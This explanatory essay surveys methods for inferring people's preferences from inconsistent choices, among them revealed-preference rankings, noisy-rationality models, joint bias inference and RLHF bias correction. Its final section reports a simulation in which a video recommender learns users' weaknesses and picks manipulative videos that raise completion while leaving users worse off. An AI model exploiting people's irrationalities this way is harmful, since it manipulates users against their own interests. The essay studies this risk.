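Economists and machine learning researchers have developed several ways to decide which of the professor's choices a helper should trust. Each method adds an assumption about which choices reveal her preferences, or about how people make mistakes, rather than fitting a utility function to everything she does.

### Ranking only where the choices agree

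The most cautious method hardly uses the idea of error. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choices conflict, the two options stay unranked.

Suppose the professor makes these choices:

| Contracts on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
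| A, B and C | A |

She never chooses B when she could have A, so A ranks above B. She never chooses C when she could have B, so B ranks above C. But she chooses C when only A and C are available, and A when all three are, so A and C are unranked.

This ranking isn't transitive, because A doesn't rank above C, but it contains no cycle. A ranking of this kind can't contain a cycle if the person chooses something from every set of options. Every option in a cycle would rank below another, so the person could never choose any of them from a set containing only those options.

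Bernheim and Rangel prove that nobody can money-pump a planner who moves only to options that their method ranks as at least as good as the current one. Suppose such a planner handles the dean's Upfront Money Pump for the professor, who would never choose A minus a fee when she could have A. The planner refuses to pay the fee, refuses B because it ranks below A, and refuses C because it is unranked against A. The professor keeps A and pays nothing. A planner who treated unranked options as interchangeable could be money-pumped, because it could pay to move from C to B and from B to A, then swap A for C at no charge and start again.

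The result depends heavily on what she does when all three contracts are available. If she took B, then B would rank above C and C above A, while A and B would be unranked. If she were willing to take any of the three, the method would rank none of them. If the observer knows only her choices between pairs, the inferred ranking is cyclic again. So the observer also needs to know what she would choose from all three, and a real professor may never have faced that choice.

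Bernheim and Rangel think her choices should guide a planner simply because they are hers, so their method doesn't need an inner rational agent. They don't claim that her choice from all three reveals what she really wants.

Bernheim and Rangel do need a rule for describing the options. They suggest including only features that would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour passes this test, but the time of the choice doesn't. Maurice's cowardice seems to fail too, because staying at home isn't cowardly if someone else decides that he should. But if "home" is a single option, he never chooses it when he could go mountaineering, assuming he picks Rome from all three. A planner choosing between home and the mountains would therefore send him to the mountains, which frighten him, even though staying at home wouldn't be cowardly if the planner chose it for him. Bernheim and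 Rangel allow analysts to draw the line differently, so an analyst could avoid this result, but only by deciding which of Maurice's reasons matter.

### The ranking that the fewest choices contradict

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) look for a complete ranking instead. For each possible ranking, they count how many of the available options in each choice rank above the one the person chose, and they pick the ranking with the lowest total. If every choice is between two options, this is the ranking that the fewest choices contradict.

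Suppose an observer has seen the professor choose A over B 50 times, B over C 40 times and C over A 10 times. The six possible rankings compare as follows:

| Ranking, best first | Choices that contradict it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 10 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 40 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 50 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 50 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 60 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 90 |

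The method picks A, B, C and treats the ten choices of C over A as mistakes.

But she chose C every time the dean offered her A or C. Her choices of C over A were rare only because he rarely offered that pair. If he had offered it another 50 times and she had taken C each time, the counts would be 50 for A over B, 40 for B over C and 60 for C over A. The least-contradicted ranking would then be C, A, B, and her choices of B over C would be the mistakes. Anyone who controls the offers can therefore influence which choices count as errors.

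Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking under one main condition. For every pair of options, the person must choose the better one more often than the worse one across all the occasions when both are available. This condition is reasonable if errors are random slips. It can fail if people overlook good options, as when a shopper's favourite jam is on a shelf they rarely look at.

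The condition also fails for the professor if she has only ever chosen between pairs, because a ranking that met it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. If she had also picked A from all three contracts 15 times, she would have chosen A 15 times and C 10 times when both were available, and the ranking A, B, C would meet the condition. That still wouldn't prove the ranking correct, because the condition has to hold for her true preferences, which the observer doesn't know.

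The two economic methods can rank the same two options in opposite orders. Suppose that out of 100 choices, someone picks A over B 45 times, B over C 45 times, C over A 5 times, and B from all three 5 times. The least-contradicted ranking is A, B, C. But this person never chooses A when C is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's method puts C above A.

Bernheim and Rangel considered following the more common choice when choices conflict, but saw two problems. First, the count depends on how the analyst defines a situation, since one situation can always be divided into several slightly different ones. Second, a person may decide best in an unusual situation, for example if they normally misunderstand the options and only one presentation makes them clear. So the rarity of a choice is evidence of error only if there is reason to think the person usually chooses correctly.

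### Noisy rationality

In machine learning, the usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If u(a) is the value of option a to the person, the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × u(a))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. If A is better than B by one unit, they pick A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. An observer who accepts this formula can infer the values that make the observed choices most likely.

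The formula describes slips well, since they are common when two options are close in value and rarer when a lot is at stake. It can't describe a reliable cycle, because it implies that a person chooses the better of two options more than half the time. No values and no β can make someone usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the coffee drinker makes each of the three circular choices equally often, the best fit gives all three cups the same value. The observer then concludes that the drinker is choosing at random, although the choices are perfectly predictable.

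The formula also assumes that people know what each option is worth to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person fits the formula exactly only if they estimate every value perfectly. The person guessing distant digits of pi can't do this, and is often wrong. If the observer has already learned from other decisions that this person chooses reliably, it has to conclude that they hardly care about the foot.

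Steinhardt and Evans give an example with a more ordinary error. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting slightly reduces the reward and doesn't make the work easier. After six days of delay, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finally does it, the observer's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the best remaining explanation is a lot of noise. An observer who also considers that people may overvalue immediate comfort never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

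Predicting a person's behavior more accurately doesn't always mean understanding their preferences better. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal but gets some details wrong may predict fewer days correctly.

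### Inferring the bias and the preference together

One remedy is to include particular biases in the model and infer them along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to near-term rewards. For example, a person might value a reward d days away in proportion to 1/(1 + d). They would then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

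In their example, a person walking to lunch sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop was closer to the starting point, so someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone there. The route suggests that the walker set out for the café and gave in to temptation. A walker who foresaw the temptation might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

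The observer considers many possible walkers, each with a different combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. It multiplies how likely each walker would be to take the observed route by how plausible that walker seemed beforehand. In one test, the walker ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three, yet the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts, as simply counting the choices would have, and had to attribute one of the trips to noise.

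People seem to reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and then showed them these routes. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the observer's initial assumptions, and it rises if the observer considers heavy noise less likely. The model also measures the walker's preference by the café's full value, before discounting. Bernheim and Rangel note that one could instead argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. On that view, the walker made the mistake when setting out for the café.

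The coffee drinker's inferred preferences depend on these assumptions. If the drinker wants less sugar but sometimes gives in to a craving, the true ranking, from best to worst, is one lump, two, three. Perhaps the drinker instead wants sweetness but habitually takes the cup with less sugar when the two taste the same, in which case the ranking is reversed. Both explanations predict the same three choices, so observing more of those choices won't distinguish them. Joint inference works only when the candidate explanations predict different behaviour in at least one situation. If the observer allows every possible kind of error, any goal again fits any behaviour.

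Knowing what kind of errors people make can be surprisingly useful for inferring their preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well an observer could infer what they wanted. They used simulations because nobody can check a real person's true goals without already assuming how that person makes mistakes.

In one of their examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether they like high or low speeds, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed, but stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore infer which they prefer. Similarly, someone who always chooses perfectly will take the better of two options whether it is better by a penny or by £100. If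 someone makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, an observer can also learn how much better one option is from how often they choose the other.

All but one of the biases Chan and colleagues tested could make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, at some strength and with enough data. But when the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The observer could avoid this without a perfect model, since knowing the type of bias and only roughly how strong it was still gave better results than assuming noise.

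### Wrong models of error in recent systems

Noisy rationality is still used despite these warnings. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better, then using the formula to turn their judgments into scores. Developers typically use one fixed β for every judgment, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). A fixed β treats errors as random, so if most people make the same error, the system learns to prefer it.

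A well-known example is a question about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although everyone in the first group also belongs to the second.

Horter and colleagues have another AI model estimate how likely a judgment is to reflect a bias, and lower β for suspicious judgments. If two answers differ by two units, a β of 1 implies that people pick the better one 88% of the time, while a β of 0.1 implies only 55%. A suspicious judgment therefore has little effect on the scores. In their tests, the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, but the adjustment still produced models that chose the correct answer more often.

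But the researchers already knew the correct answers to these questions. For some kinds of bias, the AI judge tended to get the direction wrong, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find out when to reverse its verdicts. Nobody could label the coffee drinker's choices this way without first deciding how much health should matter.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who learns from experience by repeatedly choosing between options that can succeed or fail. The user may misperceive the results, and the observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. To the user, the option seems to succeed 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time would behave exactly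 the same way, so an observer who doesn't know the true success rates can't tell the two users apart, however many choices they see.

Confirmation bias is different, because how the user perceives a failure depends on what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. One drawback of this test is that the observer has to spoil the user's results. Another is that it can miss a fixed bias, for example in someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

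Joint inference has also improved predictions of what AI systems will do. Abels and colleagues gave language models priorities to follow, then estimated both the models' preferences and the flaws in their decisions. This predicted new choices better than assuming that the models followed the given priorities, whether perfectly or with some imprecision in their choices. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences may differ from the intended ones partly because the assumptions they made about utility and behaviour don't fit well.

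Other researchers try to explain why the errors occur. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, so an observer can infer what someone has forgotten instead of assuming they no longer want it. This could help with the shopper who forgets the soap. But the method assumes that the person and the observer both know how the situation works, and its memory model is probably too simple for realistic cases.

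### Overruling people and exploiting them

If a method discards some choices as errors, whoever decides which ones to discard has some power over the result. Bernheim and Rangel try to limit this power. They discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and they call it a mistake only if it conflicts with choices the person made under better conditions. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Calling this a mistake doesn't require questioning the visitors' values, since they don't want to be hit by a car.

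This limit is harder to apply to Joe in the cafeteria, whose choices depend on the display and so leave cake and fruit unranked. If an analyst decides that a prominent cake distracts Joe and discards the choices he makes when the cake is prominent, fruit ranks above cake. Discarding the choices he makes when the fruit is prominent would reverse the ranking. Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, discarding choices can only add comparisons, so an analyst who wants a definite answer has a reason to find more mistakes.

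Bernheim and Rangel accept some paternalism when almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. They suggest replacing the suspect choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is unimpaired. This method still relies on choices, but not the person's own, and someone has to decide who counts as similar.

A system that learns how people go wrong can also use this knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that recommends one video a day from a thousand. Each video matches the user's tastes to some degree, and also uses tricks, such as cliffhangers, to which the user is more or less susceptible. If r is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and s is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that the user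 watches to the end is

exp(−r² − s²).

Watching a video is worth 10 − 100r² to the user, compared with doing something else. Suppose one video suits the user's tastes perfectly but has poorly chosen tricks, with r² = 0 and s² = 0.7. The user has a 50% chance of finishing it and would gain 10 by doing so. Another video has r² = 0.2 and s² = 0.1. The user has a 74% chance of finishing it but would lose 10 by doing so. A service that wants people to finish videos will recommend the second.

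In the simulation, users finished about 77% of the videos from a service that had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses, but it left them worse off by about 2.4 a day on average. When a service chose the best video for their tastes, they finished only about 46% but were better off by about 3. Among the services designed only to get people to finish videos, the one that started with information about users' tastes did the least harm at first and more as it learned their weaknesses, while the one that started with information about their weaknesses did the most harm at first and less as it learned their tastes.

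Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it would be better to teach it the values directly than to have it infer them from behaviour and biases. The numbers come from a model in which Gorman and Armstrong chose how much a bad video harms the user, so the numbers don't measure the harm that real services do. In the simulation, knowledge of people's weaknesses isn't harmful by itself, since a service with this knowledge could still choose the video that the user would like best. But Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to find the right assumptions about human error by trial and improvement. Until they do, a system may know how to exploit people's mistakes but still be wrong about what they want.
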